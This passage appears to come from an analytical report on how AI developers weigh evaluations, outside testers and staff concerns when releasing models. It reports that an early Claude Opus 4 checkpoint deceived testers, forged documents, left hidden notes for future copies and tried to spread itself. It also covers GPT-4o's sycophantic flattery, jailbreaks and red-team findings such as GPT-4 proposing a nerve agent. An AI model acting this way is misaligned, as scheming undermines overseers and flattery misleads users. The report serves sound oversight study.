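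The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had not put these safeguards in place. If so, the company had broken its own framework and therefore California's SB 53. OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous, that it had meant the requirement to apply only to models that also have long-range autonomy, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated such autonomy. It based this last claim on indirect tests and the judgement of its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. In September, Not For Private Gain (2026) still listed the episode as one reason to doubt OpenAI's compliance.

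The framework's text supports the critics' reading better than OpenAI's. It mentions long-range autonomy when it describes the risk from hacking, but the adjacent list of required safeguards doesn't include that condition. OpenAI's reading does fit the rule's purpose, because a model that can't act alone for long is less likely to evade the company's controls. That reading would have been more convincing if OpenAI had written the condition down before it needed it.

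OpenAI also applied two standards of proof in this decision. It assumed that the model was capable of hacking because nobody could rule it out. It had no mature way to measure the danger of autonomy, yet it accepted the lack of a demonstration as grounds for going ahead. If the staff had applied the first standard to both, the safeguards would have been necessary under either reading of the rule.

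### Asking staff whether a model could replace them

Evaluators sometimes run out of tests that can measure a model's progress. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities a model needs for AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve. By August 2026, Anthropic's clearest tests of these abilities no longer showed progress because the models were already scoring near the top. When this happens, a company can still ask its employees to judge a model's abilities.

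Anthropic surveyed 16 of its staff about Claude Opus 4.6, which was released in February 2026. It asked whether a better scaffold and tools could make the model a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. None of the 16 thought so. Anthropic used this result as part of its case that the model had not reached the company's threshold for automating AI research.

Even if the 16 had been a random sample, the result could still have occurred if about one in six of their colleagues would have said yes. The larger problem is that people may not be able to answer such a question well. METR (2026) criticised the survey's small sample and the coarseness and framing of its questions. It accepted Anthropic's conclusion about the risk but found the evidence for it inadequate. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that earlier research had shown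 how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to similar surveys. In METR's own 2025 experiment, 16 experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when they had taken 19% longer.

Staff may also have mixed motives. One researcher might not want to call a model an adequate replacement for a junior colleague, while another may be proud of having built it. Judging the model to be an adequate replacement would have meant more safeguards and more work for everyone.

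For its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic surveyed 18 staff. One thought the company already had such a replacement, and four thought there was an even chance it would have one within three months. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the answers with the respondents, as had happened with the previous model, but this time it did not do so. Such discussions can clear up misunderstandings about what "replacement" means. They can also hide a warning if staff follow up only the alarming answers, because that can reduce the number of such answers but not increase it.

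### A speed-up of about two

METR's further objection to the February argument was that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could replace any researcher entirely. By July, Anthropic had a threshold that dealt with acceleration directly. As Cotra (2026) summarises it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if AI is a plausible cause.

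In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research significantly, but less than twofold. METR also saw the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

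The public sentence was true, just as it is true that a hacking score of 19.7% is below a threshold of 20%. But it left out the doubt in the private version, an example of what March and Simon call uncertainty absorption. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which Anthropic intended as an early warning.

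METR then made its own estimate for October, after eleven weeks at the company and about fifteen interviews with staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figure, based on a combined index of benchmark scores, as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

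These numbers don't establish that Anthropic had reached a factor of two, but they are also far from ruling it out, so the answer depends on whoever chooses the standard. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, concluded that Anthropic had already passed the threshold. Someone who wanted proof, or who counted only the part of the speed-up due to AI, could reasonably have disagreed.

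In early November, Anthropic said in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its findings on 5 November. On 10 November, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from its current models, so the disagreement about August is still unresolved.

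We can't tell whether METR's findings prompted the change. Lawyers also have to approve a prospectus, and they may have wanted a plainer statement than the one in the August report because investors can sue over a risk that the company played down. Outsiders can do little to check the judgement themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster.

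## Outside testers and what becomes of their advice

METR could estimate how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research only because Anthropic gave it access. Outsiders who test a model before its release also depend on the developer for access. The developer's staff choose whom to invite, which checkpoint to provide and how long the testers get, and they influence how much of the testers' advice reaches the executives.

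### How outsiders get access

OpenAI recruits red-teamers from a network of individual experts, research institutions and civil society groups. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes other assessments the company commissions, which go beyond attacking a model's safeguards. Some research organisations run their own tests for a dangerous ability, while others review OpenAI's methods when the experiments need more infrastructure than outsiders have. Specialists may also try a model on problems from their own field and score how much it would help a novice.

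By default, OpenAI gives outside testers a model that is ready for the public. If a test requires more, it may provide an early checkpoint, a version that answers harmful requests, or the model's written reasoning. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said outside assessors of o3 had received early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. METR was among the testers who said they had little time with o3, according to a summary of TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*.

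Outside advice about the final version arrives when a delay is most expensive. Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme (covertly work against their developers), says that until recently outsiders often got only the final version. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing only the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident.

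Outsiders who work for OpenAI sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. In one contract excerpt OpenAI has released, the tester's own work counts as OpenAI's confidential information. Another excerpt, apparently from a different agreement, lets researchers publish noncommercial work without approval if their results come from a version already available to the public. Under those terms, a researcher who found a fault before launch could reproduce it afterwards and publish it, but too late to affect the decision to release.

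OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, either in money or in free use of its models, and some decline. Payment never depends on the result. Testers may still soften their criticism if they hope to be invited back.

The recipients of the findings are harder to identify. Gaulkin (2023), in *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do*, names Sarah Shoker, an OpenAI research scientist, as the person credited with the national security red-teaming of GPT-4. In 2026 Lama Ahmad was the company's frontier assurances lead. OpenAI has not said whether the Safety Advisory Group reads outside reports in full or gets a summary from someone in a role like Shoker's or Ahmad's. Whoever writes such a summary can leave out outside testers' doubts as easily as those of colleagues.

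### The GPT-4 red team

OpenAI hired about 50 academics and other experts to test GPT-4 over six months in 2022, according to *OpenAI's red team* (Murgia, 2023). Most of the testers interviewed earned about $100 an hour and worked 10 to 40 hours each. Andrew White, a chemical engineer, got the model to propose a new nerve agent. After he connected it to scientific papers and a directory of manufacturers, it found somewhere to make the agent. OpenAI used the testers' findings to retrain the model before launch.

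One tester, Nathan Labenz, worked much longer hours and came away much less satisfied. He had co-founded a video company that was an OpenAI customer, got a preview of GPT-4 in August 2022 and asked to join the safety review. Labenz says in his November 2023 essay *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* that he tested the model for two months at 80 hours a week, or about 700 hours in total. If the other testers kept to Murgia's range, Labenz did between a quarter and more than half of all the outside testing.

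Labenz recalls that the project had about 30 participants, that only half of them were engaged, and that OpenAI gave them little guidance. The version of the model they tested tried to satisfy any request. When Labenz posed as an anti-AI radical, it suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named them. Late in the project, OpenAI gave them a version it expected to refuse unsafe requests, but that version still answered when asked how to kill as many people as possible.

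Labenz nevertheless told OpenAI to go ahead with the launch, because he thought GPT-4 would do far more good than harm. But he worried that OpenAI did not have the model under control and was not on course to control a more powerful one. He asked whether the company had set conditions for the release, and what it would do if future models remained uncontrollable. Staff said they could not discuss it.

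Labenz then consulted friends in AI safety research, who suggested talking to OpenAI's board. The director he reached had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 but had never used it, while Labenz had been using it for more than two months. Another red-teamer told OpenAI about the conversation. Staff called Labenz to a video meeting and removed him from the project, saying, "We've heard you're talking to people outside of OpenAI". According to Labenz, when the director looked into it, staff said Labenz could not be trusted. The director thanked him and said she would handle it internally from then on.

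This is one man's account, and OpenAI had a legitimate reason to object if a tester discussed an unannounced model with outsiders. But the director asked the people Labenz was criticising whether to believe him, so the second channel that Downs recommended was not independent of the first. The director could have tested some of Labenz's claims by using GPT-4 herself, without relying on anyone's opinion of him.

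Labenz later came to view OpenAI more favourably. A few weeks after his removal, the company launched ChatGPT with a weaker model, and he took this as a sign that it was testing its safeguards carefully. Those safeguards also worked much better than the ones he had tested. But he says a prompt he had written to make GPT-4 deceive people into giving up information kept working on every version until late 2023.

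Many of the other testers thought the process was rigorous. Several who worked on security told Murgia the model's answers became considerably safer during the months of testing. Lauren Kahn of the Council on Foreign Relations spent about 10 hours with GPT-4, mostly on a version without safeguards, and did not find it very frightening. Four people who had tested OpenAI's models, including Labenz, spoke to Sherwood News for *The crash test dummies for new AI models*. Most considered the process robust and said the company acted on their findings. One had tested five or six successive versions of GPT-4o over three months. Another described the staff in charge as "a bunch of very busy people trying to do infinite work".

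OpenAI chose these people, paid many of them and bound them to secrecy, so they may have judged the company more kindly than a random group of experts would have. I still wouldn't dismiss their views, because they were mostly answering a narrower question than Labenz was. A chemist who reports a dangerous answer and later sees the model refuse to give it has good evidence that OpenAI listens to testers. But that change doesn't show what would make the company hold back a model, which is what Labenz wanted to know.

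Advice about the wider product seems to have had less effect than advice about particular answers. Several testers warned about connecting GPT-4 to the internet and other software through plug-ins. OpenAI launched plug-ins in March 2023, the same month as GPT-4, and said it had tested them first.

### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4

In 2025 an outside group advised Anthropic not to release a model, which none of the GPT-4 testers mentioned here had done. Anthropic reported the advice in the system card it published with Claude Opus 4 that May.

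Apollo tested an early checkpoint of an Anthropic model in situations where deceiving people would help the model reach a goal. The model deceived more often than any other frontier model Apollo had studied, and sometimes persisted when questioned. It forged legal documents, left hidden notes for future copies of itself and tried to write self-spreading programs. Apollo thought these efforts would probably have failed, and many of its scenarios were extreme. Apollo still advised Anthropic not to release that version to customers or staff.

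Anthropic said its evaluators had seen similar behaviour in early versions. It blamed much of the problem on the model's tendency to follow harmful instructions in a system prompt, the standing instructions a business gives a model before users talk to it. Staff had accidentally left out a set of training data meant to prevent this. Anthropic trained the model further and reported that the problem was largely gone.

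Anthropic did not repeat Apollo's tests on the final version. It was confident that the changes had also fixed what Apollo found, because its own tests had shown the same fault in early versions and now showed a great improvement. The inference was sensible, but further training can fix a model's behaviour in the situations staff test without fixing it elsewhere. Repeating Apollo's tests would have given more direct evidence.

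It is unclear how much Apollo's warning changed. Anthropic did not release the version Apollo warned about, but that version was an early checkpoint, which a company normally keeps training and never intends to sell. Anthropic's own staff also knew about the fault and might well have repaired it without Apollo. Apollo's report may have made the repair more urgent or thorough, but we would need dated messages or drafts from before and after the report to know.

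The outside group's advice had a clearer effect on what the public knew. Anthropic could have described the final model without mentioning that the group had opposed releasing an earlier one. Because Anthropic published the advice, readers could ask why nobody had repeated the tests.

### When a finding changes safeguards or access

In June 2026, an outside finding seems to have helped take two already released models off the market. Anthropic had just launched Claude Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for selected partners. Within days, the Trump administration ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including some of its own employees, and Anthropic turned both models off for everyone. The company said officials had given it verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) in Fable 5. It considered the problem narrow and said the technique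 could also affect other companies' models.

Sherwood News cites a Wall Street Journal report that the order followed talks between officials and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Amazon's researchers had reportedly used specific prompts to get past some of Fable 5's restrictions.

The link between the government's order and the withdrawal is well established, because Anthropic's own statement confirms it. The link between Amazon's finding and the order rests on a newspaper report, and the administration may have had other motives, since Anthropic was already suing the government over the Pentagon's decision to blacklist it. Amazon is also an unusual outside group because it is a major investor in Anthropic. Red-teamers routinely report jailbreaks to evaluators, and the usual result is a patch. This report apparently went through a chief executive and the Treasury Secretary and led to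 a worldwide shutdown.

Government institutes normally work more quietly. In August 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology agreed with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release. Its testing body is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and Britain has a similar one, the AI Security Institute. In September 2025 OpenAI described how both had tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use a computer for its user. CAISI found two weaknesses that, combined with another attack, let an intruder control the agent's computer about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day of getting the report. The British institute sent more than a dozen reports on safeguards against biological misuse, and OpenAI changed its software, monitoring and enforcement in response.

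These fixes are easier to attribute to outside testers than the withdrawal of Fable 5 is, because the institutes reported specific faults and OpenAI fixed them. However, OpenAI is the only source for the timing. The fixes also do not show that either institute could have persuaded OpenAI to postpone a launch, which is a much bigger sacrifice than fixing a fault.

OpenAI left an even clearer record when it prepared gpt-oss, a model it released in 2025 for anyone to download. It wanted to know whether an attacker could retrain the model to reach the High threshold in biology or hacking. Outside reviewers spent several weeks examining the test results and the retraining method, and OpenAI changed the method in response. It then published a list of the recommendations it had accepted and its reasons for rejecting the others. Such a list for every release would help researchers measure outsiders'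 influence, but even this one shows only that the reviewers improved the evidence, not whether better evidence changed the decision.

### Working inside OpenAI

On 12 September 2026, after details of the Hugging Face attack came out, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. Anthropic had made a similar pledge. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations whose staff would work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

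Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six spending four months studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them and whether anyone would notice. METR is to look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests may have missed in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and sets its own priorities within that run. Transluce reviews the quality of OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and similar faults. Goodfire analyses what happens inside a model as it trains, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares this to contract work and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

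The assessors can see much more than ordinary outside testers. METR gets checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from the training run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI's staff use, along with the models' unedited reasoning, internal tests and safety case documents. An outsider who receives a finished model a week before launch can't check whether the tests that staff used during its training were any good.

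Transluce also says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that nobody had access to OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. Apollo may speak freely only to employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

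The limits on conversation matter because the leaders who needed to know about the agents' message board that summer had not heard about it. An assessor with access to Slack might have come across a mention of it. An assessor who could talk only to approved employees would have needed someone from the right team on the list, and an employee who disagreed with a manager might not want OpenAI to be told about the conversation.

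Apollo can publish what it learns from OpenAI employees only if it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it, a step called attestation. This protects OpenAI if an employee says something mistaken in casual conversation. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

Readers can learn less from a refusal if OpenAI refuses often. Suppose that one in five of the statements Apollo wants confirmed would embarrass the company. If OpenAI refuses to confirm 80% of these and 10% of the harmless ones, about two-thirds of its refusals conceal something embarrassing. If it instead refuses half of the harmless ones because they are confidential, the share falls to about 29%. Apollo could help by publishing how many statements it submitted and how many OpenAI confirmed.

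OpenAI may ask the assessors to cut confidential information from their reports. Apollo's agreement bars OpenAI from requesting a cut just because a finding is unfavourable, and both Apollo and Transluce may explain how redactions affected their conclusions. But Transluce can't publish any results about models that only OpenAI's staff use, so the public will learn nothing from its report about the model in the pilot that they are least able to examine themselves. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, adds that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That is normal for a security hole, but if OpenAI releases the model in the meantime, customers may start using it before they hear about the problem.

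Transluce takes a dispute first to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the board's Safety and Security Committee. It can also go directly to the committee, which will receive its full, unredacted report. Transluce is in a much better position than Labenz was in 2022, because the committee can delay a release and Transluce can reach it without breaking any rules. Directors would still need to judge the findings for themselves instead of asking the staff under review whether the assessors are reliable.

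OpenAI keeps a lot of control under the arrangement because it chose the organisations, must approve the people Transluce sends, and decides on requests for more access. Transluce takes no payment for its six weeks, but it hopes to begin a broader assessment in early 2027. The two sides have not settled the details, so Transluce will write its report while it still needs OpenAI's agreement for that assessment. OpenAI faces some pressure too, because Transluce will publish what access it requested and what OpenAI refused, and people would notice if a harsh report ended the relationship.

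EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (4 December 2026) quotes Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". If that is right, Apollo may be unable to answer the questions it came to investigate. Still, Apollo was willing to criticise OpenAI publicly within three weeks of the announcement, even though it depends on OpenAI for access.

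More access alone would not give the assessors influence over releases. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (September 2026) warned that the work "may not amount to much" if companies give the findings little weight in their decisions. The published terms for Apollo and Transluce let them explain what they could not see, but do not require OpenAI to wait for their reports before releasing a model.

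## When product results and staff concerns disagree

Product managers propose launch dates, set the usage targets that teams work towards, and help decide which versions of a model go into user trials. When policy or model behaviour staff object to a version that does well on those targets, executives may have to weigh its usage figures against the staff's opinion.

OpenAI has often measured ChatGPT's results by how many people come back. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. In early 2023, OpenAI hired a company to measure how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, who had worked on products at Dropbox and Instacart and became head of ChatGPT in 2025, recalled that this was controversial because researchers did not see why usage mattered.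 By April 2025, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure of an update.

Policy staff had won an earlier dispute. In 2020 some of them worried about Replika, an app that used OpenAI's technology to create chatbot companions. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, tested how OpenAI's model handled questions about eating disorders and suicide, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Other employees argued that adults should be free to do what they wanted. OpenAI and Replika eventually parted ways, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content.

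### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was then ChatGPT's default model, and OpenAI had updated it several times since launch. For each update, engineers trained the model further with reward signals, which are scores that make some replies more likely and others less likely. In April they added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change looked beneficial when staff tested it separately.

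Engineers made many candidate versions, and staff narrowed them to a handful. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks before a launch in this order:

| Check | What it measured | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness | Generally good, including on behaviour |
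| Expert testing, or "vibe checks" | Whether replies felt helpful, respectful and in line with the Model Spec | Some testers felt that something was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health; catastrophic risks and red-teaming for frontier models | The finalists had scored among the highest of the candidates |
| A/B test | Thumbs up and down, side-by-side preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users preferred it and were more likely to return daily |

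An A/B test gives different users different versions of a product and compares what they do. OpenAI's Model Spec prohibited sycophancy, but none of the four checks tested specifically for it. Only the safety evaluations could formally block a launch, and they focused on deliberate misuse of the model. OpenAI also tested for deception and invented facts, but used those results mainly to track progress.

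The version that did best with users became known inside the company as HH. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe the vibe check as coming after the A/B test. The order matters because testers consulted before an A/B test help decide whether any user should see the model, but testers consulted afterward have to argue against a version that has already done well with users. On either account, the decision makers had both results.

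The two accounts differ more on what the testers said. According to OpenAI, some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing. But a member of the Model Behavior team told the newspaper that the team had found HH off, and three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The team thought HH was too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed the problem on Slack but never recorded it as a formal finding. If so, decision-makers may have received only a vague version of a fairly precise complaint, which would be an example of uncertainty absorption.

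OpenAI said it had to decide whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". The company launched it because users in the trial had responded well. Turley oversaw the update, but neither account shows who approved it. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former US government technologists, lists the approval process among its open questions.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. One asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Others reported more dangerous replies, including one that endorsed a user's decision to stop taking medication. Staff watched the early feedback over the weekend and by Sunday had concluded that the update was a mistake. Late that night they changed the model's standing instructions to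 reduce the flattery. On Monday they began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Meanwhile, the ChatGPT teams gathered in a makeshift war room to find the cause.

OpenAI concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Its early assessment was that a new signal and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

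OpenAI restored GG, a version from late March. GG was one of "the last couple of" updates that, Sam Altman had written, made the chatbot too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. So even during the rollback, OpenAI put measured gains ahead of fixing known sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. HH probably explains few of these because it was available for only a few days, while GG was the default for much longer.

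### What OpenAI promised and what followed

On 2 May OpenAI said it would treat issues such as deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its user trials, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle updates and their known limitations.

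OpenAI has expanded its tests. In October 2025 it added evaluations of emotional reliance and mental health, and in August 2026 it published its first dedicated tests for users under 18. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the system card for an October 2026 update, has sections on mental health, deception of users and performance on cases users had flagged.

It is much less certain whether OpenAI has ever delayed a launch because of the promise. There appears to be no public example of it delaying a ChatGPT update because testers disliked the model's behaviour while the user data looked good. In 2026 it withdrew its long-running model from staff because of how the model behaved, but it was acting on documented incidents, and the model was not publicly available. The public might also never hear about a blocked update. The former officials at Georgetown noted in July 2025 that outsiders could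 not verify the company's fixes.

The October 2026 update is a harder case for the promise. On a test of whether the model encourages emotional reliance in under-18s, the version for free users scored 0.734, down from 0.927 for its predecessor, according to 华尔街见闻's *GPT-6今起免费用，拒答变少，话变多了* (2026). If the score is the share of acceptable replies, as in OpenAI's earlier tests of this kind, unacceptable replies rose from about 7% to 27%. OpenAI released the model despite the lower score. The scores don't show whether staff objected or which other protections the company relied on, and such tests have been poor predictors of how often a behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

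Pressure to raise usage also returned quickly. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating, and some users found it cold. In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. That December, Altman asked for "better use of user signals" and wanted OpenAI at the top of LM Arena, a leaderboard based on which of two answers users prefer. Tangermann, in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*, treats this as an invitation to more sycophancy. That reading goes further than Altman's words, since complaints are user signals too, but OpenAI was again targeting users' immediate preferences.

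### Why the number tends to win

In a hypothetical trial, 100,000 people get the old version of a model and another 100,000 get a new one. The next day, 50% of the first group and 51% of the second return. Chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.2 percentage points, so the gain is almost certainly real. A product manager can project it across hundreds of millions of users and present the total, while the tester's objection rests on an impression that the new model is too eager to please.

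Executives can also defend launching the update more easily than holding it back. If they hold it back, they give up visible growth to prevent harm that nobody will observe. If they launch it and something goes wrong, they can point to a successful trial. An executive who cares equally about growth and harm could therefore still favour the growth figure.

A larger trial would not have solved the problem with HH, because a higher return rate would still have been treated as a good result. Someone who returns every day because a chatbot calls them a genius raises that rate. If one in every 1,000 people in the trial became dependent on the new version in this way, those 100 people would appear in the results as satisfied users.

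HH's training made the trial an even weaker check. OpenAI had rewarded the model for getting thumbs up and then used thumbs up to help judge the result, so a fault caused by seeking approval would look like an improvement. The vibe check was more independent of the training, which was a good reason to give it extra weight when it disagreed with the trial. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the developer Willison calls OpenAI's decision to follow the tests and trial over the vibe check the "biggest miss".

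OpenAI also had some evidence that more use was not always good. In autumn 2024, its researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Unhappy people may use it more, so this does not prove that heavy use caused the worse outcomes. The finding is still a reason to ask who is coming back, and why, before counting a higher return rate as a success.

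### Interviews with responsible-AI staff

People who do this work elsewhere describe similar arguments. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on 25 interviews, mostly with current or former responsible-AI staff at technology companies, and about 40 hours of observation at talks, conferences and webinars. The interviewees seldom met open hostility. One, called Sam in the paper, said teams would agree with a suggestion and then reply, "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch."

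Product managers controlled the time and money needed to act on a concern, so staff without authority had to persuade them. One interviewee avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and instead offered to help make a better product. Reviews went more smoothly when they began at the design stage, but teams often asked for one only after training the model, when any serious change could delay the release. The minority of interviewees whose companies required assessments early in development usually welcomed them.

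James, an intern at a company that made its money from engagement, gives the clearest account of the burden of proof. To restrict a feature, his team had to show that the company would lose more by leaving it alone. He never saw evidence that concrete. By default, the company carried on with whatever increased engagement, even though its systems were poorly suited to collecting the evidence it demanded.

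Frequent reorganisations made persuasion harder by breaking up the relationships it relied on. James had three bosses in three months. Interviewees also feared for their careers because companies promoted people for improving product measures. Several thought the risk was greater for staff from marginalised groups.

For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners about how their organisations handled responsible AI work and what they wanted to change. The most common problems were a lack of accountability, poorly informed trade-offs over performance, and incentives that discouraged the work. Companies mostly reacted to outside pressure. OpenAI similarly added sycophancy tests to its launch process after the public complaints, although researchers there were already studying related problems. Participants in a workshop on the early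 findings recommended letting people at several levels veto a product, but the study did not test whether vetoes work.

Both studies rely on what people said about their own jobs, and those who agree to such interviews may be unusually frustrated. Ali and colleagues approached more than 150 people, many of whom declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. The interviewees worked largely on fairness and related questions before chatbots became a mass product. Neither study measured how often staff concerns proved right. Although both are good evidence of how launch pressure works, they are weak evidence of how much harm it does.

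### Bard and Meta

Google's release of its chatbot Bard shows that specific warnings can also fail to stop a launch. Drawing on internal documents and interviews with 18 current and former employees, Bloomberg reported in April 2023 that staff had tested Bard before its public launch that March. One called it a pathological liar. Another found that its advice on landing a plane would lead to a crash, and a third found that its scuba diving advice could kill. In February, an employee had asked the company not to launch Bard in a message that nearly 7,000 colleagues viewed.

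Bloomberg also reported that Jen Gennai, who led Google's AI governance work, had overruled a risk evaluation in which members of her team said Bard was not ready. Gennai replied that the decision was not hers alone. She said she had added risks to the reviewers' list and sent the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited, experimental launch with stronger safeguards and disclaimers. Google said responsible AI remained a top priority.

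If Gennai is right, the warning reached Google's leaders intact and they accepted the risk. In the HH decision, by contrast, OpenAI discounted the testers because their objection was subjective. As far as we know, Google had no favourable trial results to weigh against its testers' concerns, but its rival ChatGPT was gaining users every week. Competitive pressure, like a measured gain, can therefore outweigh staff concerns.

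Meta planned to change who raises concerns. NPR reported in May 2025 that the company intended to automate up to 90% of its reviews of privacy and social risks for new features on apps such as Instagram and WhatsApp. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision with a list of requirements, which the team would confirm it had met. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and keeping human experts for new and complex issues. According to NPR, internal documents showed it was also considering automating reviews in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

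Automation could make routine reviews quicker and more consistent, and it would spare staff much of the bargaining that Ali and colleagues describe. But a questionnaire can only catch problems that somebody thought to ask about, so it would have missed the complaint about HH unless it included a question on flattery. These reviews mostly concern app features, so they are an imperfect guide to how Meta releases its models.

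A second Meta case shows that policy staff do not always favour caution. In August 2025 Reuters obtained the company's internal content standards for chatbots, a document of more than 200 pages setting out which replies staff and contractors should accept when training the models. It permitted romantic or sensual conversations with children. Legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the standards, as had Meta's chief ethicist. Meta confirmed the document was authentic, said the examples were erroneous and inconsistent with its policies, and removed them after Reuters asked about them.

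An evaluator who tested a chatbot against those standards would have passed behaviour that most parents would consider appalling. Reuters also reported, citing employees, that Mark Zuckerberg had scolded product managers for being too cautious about digital companions and complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. This account suggests that the teams were under pressure, but it does not show that the pressure led to this rule.

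### The dispute over adult mode

By contrast, OpenAI indefinitely shelved its planned "adult mode" in March 2026 after staff, investors and advisers objected, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. Altman had announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT would allow erotic conversations for adults, reversing the rule that had followed the Replika dispute. OpenAI first planned to launch the feature in December, then in the first quarter of 2026.

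Staff had questioned how the feature served the company's mission. Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president in charge of product policy, told colleagues that she opposed it. According to a Wall Street Journal article cited by Futurism, OpenAI fired her in January 2026 over an allegation of sex discrimination, which she denies, and said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. OpenAI's advisory board on well-being unanimously opposed the plan, with one adviser warning of creating a "sexy suicide coach".

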